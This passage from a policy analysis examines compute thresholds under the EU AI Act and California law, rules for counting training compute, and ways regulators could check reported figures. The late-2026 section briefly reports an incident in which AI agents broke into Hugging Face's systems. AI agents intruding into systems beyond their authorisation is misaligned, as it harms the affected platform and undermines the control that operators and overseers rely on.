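Heim and Koessler say Hooker misunderstands what thresholds are for. They see a threshold as a filter that selects models for study, which it can do even if some of those models turn out to be harmless. The EU's presumption, which a provider can contest, works this way.

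The filter argument works less well for capable models that fall below the threshold. Testing a harmless model unnecessarily wastes the developer's time and money, but the developer of a dangerous model that the threshold misses may not have to run any tests. Erben and colleagues point out that the Commission's power to designate such models eases the problem in the EU. The three American states have no such power, so a threshold that is too high does more damage there.

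Whether regulators should raise or lower a threshold depends on which models they want to cover. They need to lower it as methods improve if the law targets a fixed danger, such as help with making a biological weapon, but raise it as training runs grow if the law targets the most advanced models of the day. The AI Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the most advanced models, which suggests a rising threshold. Society may also adapt to a danger over time, or more people may try to exploit it, and training compute doesn't measure either change.

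### How many models exceed each threshold

Among models up to mid-2025, Epoch AI has identified 33 at or above 10^25 FLOP and another 22 that it can't confidently rule out. Only nine of the 33 have a compute estimate that Epoch AI rates as high-precision, and eight have no numerical estimate.

xAI's Grok-3 is the only model on the list with a high-precision estimate above 10^26, at 4.6 × 10^26. Epoch AI also estimates Claude Opus 4 at 1.5 × 10^26, but calls the figure speculative and gives a range of 0.5 to 2 × 10^26.

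The table compares this list with three forecasts. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects the number of notable models, such as highly cited or state-of-the-art ones. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, forecasts the number of foundation models.

| Threshold | Source | Date | Number of models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 | Epoch AI's list | Mid-2025 | 33, and possibly 22 more |
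| 10^25 | Erben and colleagues | August 2025 to August 2026 | 25 to 2,007 |
| 10^25 | *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* | End of 2028 | 103 to 306 |
| 10^26 | Epoch AI's list | Mid-2025 | 1, and possibly others |
| 10^26 | Epoch AI's projection | Start of 2027 | about 30 (10 to 80) |
| 10^26 | Epoch AI's projection | Start of 2030 | 235 (61 to 528) |

Erben and colleagues made separate forecasts for August 2025, January 2026 and August 2026. The lowest and highest values across the three dates are 25 and 2,007. A range this wide is almost useless for deciding how many staff a regulator needs.

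Many models are also close enough to the threshold for measurement error to matter. Of the 25 models with numerical estimates on Epoch AI's list, 12 are no higher than 2.2 × 10^25, so an error of average size for benchmark-based estimates could put any of them at or below the threshold. Assumptions can matter too. Inflection-2.5's developer reported using 40 per cent of GPT-4's compute, which would be 8.4 × 10^24 on Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4, but Epoch AI listed the model at 10^25 because it outperformed an earlier model trained with that amount.

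Erben and colleagues advise the EU to target the 10 to 20 most advanced models and to raise the threshold to 10^26. More than 20 models, including GPT-4 from 2023, had already exceeded the existing threshold by mid-2025. Under Epoch AI's projection, the number of models above 10^26 would pass through the 10-to-20 range during 2026 and keep growing. A fixed threshold can't keep selecting 10 to 20 models, because old models stay above it as new ones arrive.

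Even if a fixed threshold captures the intended number of models, they may not be the intended models. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said on 4 December 2026 that most of the Claude models the company released that year took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Some of these models advanced the frontier of AI capability. McCandlish said that outsiders had generally overestimated Anthropic's compute and that many recent gains came from better algorithms.

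If most Claude models were trained with less than 10^26 operations, a threshold at that level would miss models that regulators would want to examine. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the discussion site LessWrong, says Anthropic confirmed that its figures include post-training. A reply points out that the largest Claude models could still exceed 10^26, since the claim covers only "most" of them. The claim comes from Anthropic itself, and the reports do not give a total for each model.

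### What the alternatives measure badly

The alternatives avoid some weaknesses of compute but have their own. Several already work alongside a compute threshold.

| Measure | Use or proposal | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Capability tests | Can support designation in the EU | Need a model to test, and results depend on the tools and effort testers use |
| Developer revenue | $500 million for some duties in California | Measures the company, not the model |
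| Number of users | A criterion for designation in the EU | Unknown before release, and misses models a company uses only internally |
| Designation by a regulator | AI Act | Requires the regulator to know about the model |
| Moving compute threshold | Hooker; Erben and colleagues | Depends on other developers' disclosures |
| Effective compute | Discussed by Heim and Koessler | Requires a reliable estimate of algorithmic efficiency |

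A revenue test would miss a new company with a powerful model and few sales, but could include a large company that earns its money from something else. California applies its revenue test only to developers that have also crossed the compute threshold, so the test reduces the burden on small developers but can't cover a model that falls below 10^26 operations.

Effective compute is the number of training operations multiplied by a factor that accounts for better methods. A run of 3 × 10^25 FLOP with methods four times as efficient as those of a reference year would count as 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP. This measure is closer to what regulators want to know, but estimates of algorithmic progress vary widely, so the multiplier would be hard to agree on.

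Hooker proposes a threshold that adjusts automatically to a percentile of the models released each year, combined with an index of several risk measures. Erben and colleagues suggest setting the threshold at one tenth of the largest known training run. With Grok-3 as the largest run, that threshold would have been 4.6 × 10^25 FLOP in 2025. Six of the 25 models with numerical estimates would have met it, including Gemini 1.0 Ultra, from 2023, but not the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Epoch AI estimates at 3.4 × 10^25 FLOP.

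A moving threshold also leaves developers unsure which rules will apply to a model they are planning. Erben and colleagues warn that leading companies could time their disclosures to influence the threshold. They lean towards continuous review by an expert body, which could respond to changes in training methods as well as to larger runs. This would require a larger permanent staff, and developers could still face unexpected changes.

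### Regulators and critics in late 2026

The EU has kept its threshold. It has also kept the duties for general-purpose models, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026) describes the Act as regulating these models "according to their capabilities".

McCandlish said Anthropic called 10^26 a starting point when it supported California's law, but since June 2026 has recommended a lower US threshold of 10^25 for models from large developers. He argued that relying on 10^26 alone had left the Hugging Face incident outside regulation. In that July 2026 incident, OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. McCandlish also wants regulators to consider what a model can do and how much AI is speeding up AI research.

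David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, opposes the lower threshold of 10^25 FLOPs. On 30 November he said it could impose costs on smaller developers and favor better-funded laboratories, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). He estimated that leading models are trained with roughly 10^27 FLOPs, a hundred times the proposed threshold. Limiting the rule to large developers, as Anthropic suggests, would address part of this objection.

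Sacks's figure can be consistent with McCandlish's if companies differ widely in efficiency. Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors, though it acknowledges that it can't see their data. If Anthropic is right, two models of similar ability from the same date could be on opposite sides of a threshold, and updating the threshold would not fix that.

Some recent proposals rely more on capability. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has outlined a law that would require risk assessments even for unreleased models, according to Portfolio's *Állami szabályozást és közös védőkorlátokat sürgetnek a vezető AI-cégek* (2026). The law would let authorities stop training or deployment above certain capability thresholds if safeguards were inadequate. OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman propose limits set relative to human abilities, which could change over time.

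OpenAI has also published the perplexity of its base models over time and suggested it as a measure for pacing AI development, according to thezvi, in *AI #197*. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text:

perplexity = e^loss

where the loss is the average per token. A model that always gives the correct next token a probability of one eighth has a perplexity of 8, and lower is better. Unlike compute, perplexity reflects improvements in data and algorithms. But it depends on the test text and on how the software divides that text into tokens, so a shared standard would have to fix both. A base model's perplexity also leaves out what it gains later from reasoning training and tools.

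The 2026 figures also matter for proposed international agreements that would limit AI by monitoring large computing clusters. backslashN worries that capable models may soon need so little compute that developers could train them on clusters too small to monitor. The same concern applies to California's first yearly review of its threshold, due by 1 January 2027.

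## What a reporting rule must specify, and how a figure can be checked

Whatever the threshold, two developers with identical training runs will report the same total only if the rule specifies what to count. Of the four documents that give detailed advice on this, only the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines are official. The others include a study by Erben and colleagues, written for the Commission's research centre, which does not represent the Commission's position. The Frontier Model Forum's 2024 brief reflects the views of its members, which are large AI companies.

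The fourth document, *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, is partly a reply to the Forum. Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025) argue that the Forum's advice would let developers leave out large parts of their work. Schreier works for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for stricter AI regulation and funds the other two authors.

### Eight things to settle

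A reporting rule must define its unit, because the total is halved if a multiply-add counts as one operation instead of two. It must also specify which kinds of operation and stages of development to include, whether numerical precision affects the count, and which estimation method developers may use. Finally, it needs an error margin, a date for the report and a list of records to keep. The table compares the four documents on each point.

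| | European Commission | Erben and colleagues | Frontier Model Forum | Casper and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit | FLOP, to two significant figures | FLOP | Total operations | Compute, with a separate threshold for cost |
| Kind of operation | Floating-point, under the AI Act | Matrix multiplication; the rest is negligible | Floating-point or integer | Everything the hardware executes |
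| Precision | Ignored | Ignored | Ignored | Not addressed |
| Method | Either | Both, then an average | Either | Any reasonable estimate |
| Stages | Most work that adds to capabilities | Parameter updates and work tied to the model's current state | Training that leads to the final model | The whole project, with two exemptions |
| Error margin | 30% | Up to 20% of the total can go untracked | Approximations under 5% | Left to regulators |
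| Time of first report | Within two weeks of knowing, often before training | Before pre-training | Not addressed | Not addressed |
| Records | Method, assumptions and uncertainties | Chips, utilisation, duration and architecture | Not addressed | Itemised report that an auditor can check |

None of the four explicitly states that a multiply-add counts as two operations. The Commission and Erben and colleagues both use a formula whose factor of 6 implies it, but none of the four explicitly forbids counting instructions on the chip instead.

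The documents also differ on multiplications by zero. Casper and colleagues count them if the hardware carries them out, while Erben and colleagues count only operations on non-zero weights. If a developer sets half the weights to zero but trains on chips that multiply by them anyway, the first count can be about twice the second.

### Which stages count

All four documents count the compute used for pre-training and for nearly all later training that changes the released model's parameters. They differ mostly on work that affects the model indirectly, such as generating synthetic data (training text that another model produces) or training a teacher (a model whose output helps train a new one).

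The Commission starts from Recital 111 of the AI Act, which includes synthetic data generation in cumulative training compute. It generally requires that providers should count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities. If a company generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, it counts the forward passes for all 100. It need not count the compute used to generate publicly accessible synthetic data, which may be impossible to tell apart from other public data. The Commission also excludes model evaluations, failed experiments, recomputed activations, and the training of teacher models and of reward models, which score another model's answers during reinforcement learning.

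Erben and colleagues propose a narrower test, under which a developer counts a computation if it directly updates the final model's parameters or creates inputs that depend on the model's current state. The developer would count the computation that generates a model's answers during its own reinforcement learning. Text that a different model wrote in advance would not add to the count, because the developer could use the same text to train any other model. Erben and colleagues acknowledge that this test is hard to reconcile with Recital 111.

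They argue on practical grounds that nobody can assign a fixed amount of compute to a sentence of synthetic data, because one developer may keep one sample in ten and another one in a hundred. They also want to avoid treating a company that generates its own data differently from one that buys it. The Commission's rule does raise this problem, because it covers all non-public synthetic data, whoever generated it. A developer that buys 500 billion tokens of text generated by a closed model has to guess the model's size. Generating that text takes 5 × 10^22 FLOP if the model has 50 billion active parameters and 5 × 10^23 if it has 500 billion.

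Casper and colleagues would count all of a project's compute, including teacher models, data preparation and discarded versions, because, they argue, developers will move work into any category that a rule exempts. Their example is DeepSeek-V3, whose developers reported direct costs of less than $6 million, excluding the cost of its teacher model, R1. However, R1 was built from V3's base model, so a rule that counts teachers would need to avoid counting the same pre-training twice. It would also need to specify how to count a teacher that helps train several models.

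They allow two exemptions. The first covers free, open resources from other organisations, since their cost is often unknown and anyone can use them. A developer's own recent open releases, such as those from the previous six months, might still count, so that publishing a half-finished model doesn't remove it from the total. The second covers work that only reduces risks to society, such as training a model to refuse criminal requests. Erben and colleagues reject an exemption for safety work because safety and capability are often hard to separate.

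Counting methods differ most for combined models. Suppose a developer trains ten models with 10^25 FLOP each and uses their weights to start one mixture-of-experts model. Under the Commission's guidelines, the developer adds up the compute behind all the weights, for a total of 10^26 FLOP. The Forum also counts all of it if the developer trains the combined model further. Erben and colleagues would count only the largest of the ten, or 10^25 FLOP, because they argue that combining models mostly reuses abilities the models already have. They concede that this could hide compute and that regulators might have to change the rule. For models merged by averaging their weights, they instead recommend adding up the compute used to train each one.

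The Commission's guidelines also define training compute in two ways. The 10^25 threshold uses a cumulative count. For other models, including those near the 10^23 criterion for general-purpose models, only compute that directly contributes to parameter updates counts. This excludes the compute used to generate synthetic text, so a small model trained mainly on such text can have a much lower official figure than under the cumulative definition.

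### One training run under four sets of rules

An invented example shows how far these choices move a total near the EU's threshold. A company pre-trains a model with 100 billion active parameters on 14 trillion tokens. One trillion of these are synthetic, the best quarter of 4 trillion tokens generated by an in-house teacher model with 200 billion active parameters. The company published none of the generated tokens. It had trained the teacher on 15 trillion tokens.

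During reinforcement learning, the new model generates 1 trillion tokens of answers and trains on all of them. It also trains on about 170 billion tokens that teach it only to refuse dangerous requests. The company recomputes all activations to save memory, which adds 2 FLOP per parameter for each training token. The figures for the reward model and the failed experiments are assumptions.

| Stage | FLOP, × 10^24 | European Commission | Erben and colleagues | Frontier Model Forum | Casper and colleagues |
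|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 8.4 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Reinforcement learning, training on answers | 0.6 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Training to refuse dangerous requests | 0.1 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Reinforcement learning, writing answers | 0.2 | Yes | Yes | Not addressed | Yes |
| Writing the synthetic data | 1.6 | Yes | No | Not addressed | Yes |
| Recomputing activations | 3.0 | No | No | No | Yes |
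| Training the reward model | 0.2 | No | No | Not addressed | Yes |
| Failed experiments | 2.0 | No | No | No | Yes |
| Training the teacher | 18.0 | No | No | Not addressed | Yes |
| **Total** | | **10.9** | **9.3** | **at least 9.1** | **34.0** |

The Commission's rules give the model a total of 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the EU's threshold. Erben and colleagues' rules give 9.3 × 10^24, which is below it, and the synthetic data accounts for the whole difference. The result under the Forum's brief depends on how the company interprets a gap in the brief. The minimum is 9.1 × 10^24, but adding the two kinds of generated text raises it to 1.1 × 10^25. Casper and colleagues' rules give more than three times the EU's threshold, and over half of that total comes from the teacher. None of these totals reaches the American threshold of 10^26.

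Small changes to the facts also change the result. If the company published its synthetic data, the Commission's total would fall to 9.3 × 10^24, below the threshold, even though the model itself would be unchanged. The guidelines contain nothing like the six-month condition that Casper and colleagues suggest. If the teacher were another organisation's free, open model, Casper and colleagues' total would fall from 3.4 × 10^25 to 1.6 × 10^25.

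Erben and colleagues would also let developers skip detailed tracking of small operations that together make up less than 20 per cent of the total, unless the regulator asks about them. In the example, everything after pre-training makes up about 10 per cent of their count, so the company could report as little as 8.4 × 10^24. A run of up to 1.25 × 10^25 could be reported as at or below the threshold. Erben and colleagues accept this because the exempt share is about as large as the error that remains after averaging two estimates.

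Many stages are far too small to matter. Erben and colleagues calculate the cost of one method of training on human preferences for Tülu 3 405B, a model from the Allen Institute for AI. For each of 150 million tokens, the developers trained the model and ran a forward pass through a frozen copy, at 8 FLOP per parameter:

8 × 405 × 10^9 × 150 × 10^6 ≈ 5 × 10^20

That is about 1/80,000 of the compute used in the model's original training, around 4 × 10^25 FLOP. The stage still raised the average benchmark score from 58.2 to 61.2, so a stage left out of the count because it is small may still have a noticeable effect on the model.

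Each set of rules suits a different purpose. Casper and colleagues' count is the hardest to game and best reflects a developer's resources, but it depends heavily on how the developer divides its work into projects. Erben and colleagues' count is the simplest to apply, but it leaves out work named in the AI Act's preamble. The Commission's count is closest to the Act's wording. Its weakest point is that it exempts published data, because publishing a dataset doesn't make the model less capable.

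### What a 30 per cent margin asks of a provider

The Commission lets providers use any estimation method if, in their best judgement, the result is accurate to within 30 per cent of the reported figure. The margin allows for the uncertainty of estimates made before training ends. Providers must document their assumptions and uncertainties.

The margin is hard to apply near the threshold. If a provider estimates its compute at 9 × 10^24, the true total could be anywhere from 6.3 × 10^24 to 1.17 × 10^25. The guidelines base the duty to notify on the estimate, not the top of that range, so the provider does not have to notify the Commission yet. It does have to monitor its actual and expected compute closely. Training on about 11 per cent more tokens than planned would take the estimate over the threshold.

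The guidelines also give a reason for more caution, because a provider may have to notify early if it can reasonably foresee that the model is "reasonably likely" to meet the threshold. If the error follows a bell curve and the 30 per cent margin covers 95 per cent of cases, an estimate of 9 × 10^24 leaves a roughly one in four chance that the true total exceeds 10^25. The guidelines don't specify whether that chance counts as "reasonably likely".

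A provider with an estimate of 1.1 × 10^25 has to notify even though the true figure could be as low as 7.7 × 10^24, because the margin doesn't raise the threshold. For any estimate between 7.7 × 10^24 and 1.43 × 10^25, the true figure could be above or below the threshold.

Two honest companies could therefore report different results for the same run. If the true total is 1.09 × 10^25, as in the example, any report from 8.4 × 10^24 to 1.56 × 10^25 is within the margin, and the highest is 1.86 times the lowest. The hardware-based and architecture-based methods differ by a factor of 1.4 on average, which the margin covers, but it does not cover a factor of 2, which Erben and colleagues cite as the usual maximum.

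Providers may choose their estimation method, and that choice can determine whether they notify. Suppose the architecture-based method gives 7.5 × 10^24 and the hardware-based method gives 1.05 × 10^25. Both can be within 30 per cent of the true figure, but only the second leads to a notification. A clearer rule would specify which figure counts. Using the top of the error range would reduce the risk of missing models above the threshold, but it would in effect lower the threshold from 10^25 to 7.7 × 10^24.

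A smaller problem is that rounding can hide whether a total exceeds the threshold. The Act applies to totals greater than 10^25, but providers report their estimate to two significant figures, so a total of 1.04 × 10^25 appears as exactly 1.0 × 10^25. Providers should therefore compare the unrounded figure with the threshold.

### Reporting before training ends

The Commission expects providers to estimate cumulative compute before the main pre-training run begins, because they have to plan and reserve the chips in advance. If the estimate is above the threshold, the provider then has two weeks to notify the Commission. The notification includes the estimate and a description of how the provider calculated it.

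Two weeks can be a large part of a training run. Pre-training the model in the example would take about 25 days on 10,000 H100s running at 40 per cent of their BF16 peak. If the company finished its estimate on the first day and took the full two weeks to notify, pre-training would be more than half complete by then.

Erben and colleagues compare six points at which a developer could report. Three to twelve months before training, the developer is still planning its data centres and can estimate the total compute only very roughly. Small test runs, two to six weeks before training, make the estimate more reliable. Erben and colleagues recommend reporting when the developer commits its chips to the run, because the estimate is then good and the developer has not yet used most of the compute. They give three different timings for this point: three to four weeks before training, one to three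 weeks, and a few days to two weeks. A regulator that wanted to use the time before training to prepare tests would need a firmer date.

They suggest two further reports, one when training is complete and one when the model is final. The first report would describe the chips, the expected utilisation, the method and its assumptions, the shortest and longest planned duration, and the main dates.

Developers that keep training the same model have no single starting date. The Commission treats later development by the same provider, even after release, as part of the same model's life, and expects the provider to keep monitoring total compute. A model released at 9 × 10^24 FLOP would therefore exceed the threshold if its provider later added 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP of reinforcement learning. This goes further than Recital 111, which describes activities "prior to deployment". The Commission's guidelines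 set a separate threshold for companies that modify someone else's model.

The size of the total still matters after notification, because the Commission will consider how far it exceeds the threshold if the provider contests the presumption. The provider's duties continue while the Commission decides. If a provider should have notified the Commission and didn't, the Commission can itself designate the model and fine the provider.

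The Forum proposes a limit on repeated reports but does not address a first report. When several versions of one foundation model exceed a threshold, the developer would report only the best version every six months. This would reduce paperwork, but the developer would decide which version is best.

### Two estimates and two kinds of average

Erben and colleagues want developers to report both a hardware-based and an architecture-based estimate, with an average of the two deciding whether the model exceeds the threshold. The main text of their study uses the geometric mean, but its annex on measurement uses the harmonic mean. For two estimates a and b,

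harmonic mean = 2 × a × b ÷ (a + b)

The harmonic mean is lower than the geometric mean whenever the estimates differ. With estimates of 8 × 10^24 and 1.3 × 10^25, the geometric mean is 1.02 × 10^25, which is above the EU's threshold, and the harmonic mean is 9.9 × 10^24, which is below it. Such cases are rare, since the two averages differ by only about 1.4 per cent when one estimate is 1.4 times the other.

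The study gives reasons for the geometric mean, which treats the two methods symmetrically when they differ by a ratio, but none for the harmonic mean. The annex may contain a mistake, since the harmonic mean would be an odd choice for authors who elsewhere prefer to overestimate compute.

The list of stages also affects which method works. A hardware-based estimate includes everything the chips did, and Erben and colleagues note that it can't separate techniques run on the same chips. They therefore advise against excluding specific techniques, yet their definition excludes synthetic data and discarded experiments. A developer that used one cluster for all its work would need a separate log for each stage to apply their definition to a hardware-based figure.

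### A rule that gives one answer

The eight provisions below could settle most of these differences. They are based on the Commission's guidelines but differ from them in several places. For example, they count synthetic data even if the developer publishes it, and they specify the estimation method instead of letting the developer choose.

1. Each addition and each multiplication counts as one operation, so a multiply-add counts as two.
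2. The total includes arithmetic on the model's weights, inputs and gradients, in integer or floating-point form. Developers may ignore minor operations that together make up less than 5 per cent.
3. An operation counts the same at every precision.
4. Developers count operations from the active parameters, the tokens and the attention calculation. They also report a hardware-based figure, with the precision behind the peak speed and the MFU.
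5. The total includes pre-training, all later training, and all text generated for training, whether or not the developer keeps or publishes it. It excludes recomputed activations, failed experiments, and the training of teachers and reward models.
6. The developer reports a best estimate and a range, and the rule states which of them decides whether the model exceeds the threshold.
7. The first report is due a fixed number of days before pre-training, with updates at the end of training and whenever later work takes the total across the threshold.
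8. The developer keeps a record of chip-hours, tokens and utilisation for each stage, including the stages it leaves out.

The fifth provision is the hardest to decide. A legislator more worried about gaming could also count teacher models' compute, which would raise the hypothetical run's total from 1.1 × 10^25 to 2.9 × 10^25 FLOP. Either rule would allow comparisons between developers if everyone followed it. The eighth provision matters for checking because nobody can verify an exclusion without knowing its size.

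Erben and colleagues suggest that regulators accept the average number of chips in use, the average utilisation and the total running time instead of separate records for every chip. They say that in a cluster of 100,000 chips, some hardware fails about every half hour, which would make individual logs very hard to use.

### Checking a reported figure

The easiest check is to compare a developer's own two estimates. Erben and colleagues would treat a gap of more than tenfold as evidence that the developer has broken the rules, and would ask for a fuller explanation when the numbers don't fit other information. The comparison can catch a misplaced zero or a total that uses the wrong parameter count, but it can't settle a case near the threshold, where estimates that differ by an ordinary factor of 1.4 can fall on opposite sides. Both estimates also come from the same company, and Erben and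 colleagues acknowledge that comparing them can't reliably expose deliberate fraud.

An estimate from electricity use would be more independent. The AI Act already requires providers to document a model's known or estimated energy consumption. Suppose each H100, with its share of servers and cooling, draws 1.4 kilowatts and runs at 40 per cent of its BF16 peak. It performs about 2.8 × 10^11 operations per joule, so a run of 10^25 operations uses about 9.8 gigawatt-hours. A provider that reported half the threshold but had used 15 gigawatt-hours on such chips would need to explain the discrepancy. The conversion depends on the chip, the precision and the utilisation, so it gives only a rough figure.

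Cloud companies have better records, since they need them for billing. They know how many chips a customer rented, for how long and with what network, which is often enough to recognise a large training run. These records also give an upper limit on how many operations the customer could have run. A run of 10^25 operations needs at least 2.8 million H100-hours at the BF16 peak, or 1.4 million at the FP8 peak, so a customer that rented fewer than 1.4 million H100-hours can't have crossed that threshold on those chips alone.

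Proving that a customer did cross the threshold is harder. In the invented example, the company's chips performed 1.6 × 10^25 operations, not counting the teacher's earlier training. The Commission's rules count only 1.1 × 10^25 of these, because the rest went on recomputed activations, failed experiments and the reward model. A regulator with only the cloud records could not tell whether the company had left out the right amount. This is the strongest practical reason for the itemised reports that Casper and colleagues propose, in which the developer must list and justify every exclusion.

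Access to the records is a further obstacle. Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that about 75 per cent of data centres are outside Europe, so the EU would need other governments or the cloud companies to cooperate. An outside record is also less useful if the developer owns its data centre or belongs to the same group as the cloud company. Erben and colleagues suggest a voluntary scheme in which developers ask their cloud company to confirm their figures.

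Inspectors could also measure the machines directly, without seeing the developer's code or data. A 2026 experiment tested this on two linked Nvidia V100s running 88 different workloads that imitated language-model training. The experimenter recorded the chips' power use, their memory activity and the traffic between them, then fitted a formula to two thirds of the workloads and tested it on the rest, repeating this with 200 random splits.

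| Signals and method | Median error |
|---|---|
| Power, memory and network, simple formula | 15.1% |
| Power only, simple formula | 12.9% |
| All three, small neural network | 10.4% |

Power alone did better than all three signals in the simple formula, which suggests that an electricity meter could provide much of the information. Even the largest of these median errors is well within the Commission's 30 per cent margin, although half the workloads had errors above the median. The error grows when the developer does not cooperate.

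The experiment used two old chips, random text and only 16-bit arithmetic, and the test workloads ran on the same machine as those used to fit the formula. A large cluster in a real data centre, by contrast, mixes number formats and spends part of its time on failures and other jobs. The result justifies a larger test of the method, but it does not show that a regulator could rely on it now.

Erben and colleagues also discuss chips that would securely log their own activity for later inspection. This could give the strongest assurance, but they say the technology is not yet available and would need agreement between governments, chip makers and cloud companies.

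### Finding runs that nobody reported

If a developer doesn't report a model, there is no figure to check. Erben and colleagues suggest that cloud companies identify their largest customers, as banks do under money-laundering rules. Regulators could also keep a map of large clusters and their owners, using public announcements and, if the law required it, chip makers' sales records.

A reported figure also deserves a closer look if the model scores far better on benchmarks than that much compute would predict. In Epoch AI's tests, compute estimates based on benchmark scores were wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average, so this method could expose a model reported at a tenth of its true total but not one reported at 9 × 10^24 FLOP instead of 1.1 × 10^25. An unusually good score can also come from better data or algorithms.

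Employees know more than any of these records show. EU law protects people who report breaches of the AI Act, and the Commission has launched separate tools for whistleblowers and complaints, according to The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants and high-risk AI*. Companies that build on someone else's model have their own channel for reporting its provider.

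On 2 August 2026, the Commission gained the power to act on such reports. It can investigate providers of general-purpose models, order corrective measures and impose fines (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). According to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*, the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, has answered common questions about them, including how systemic-risk classification relates to compute thresholds.

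The Commission's evaluation unit has 36 staff (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*), about one for each of the 33 models that Epoch AI had identified as trained with at least 10^25 FLOP by mid-2025. A panel of 60 independent experts supports the enforcement work, The Brussels Times reports. With so few people, the Commission will probably have to accept most compute figures as reported and save detailed checks for totals that are close to the threshold or far from what the model's performance suggests.
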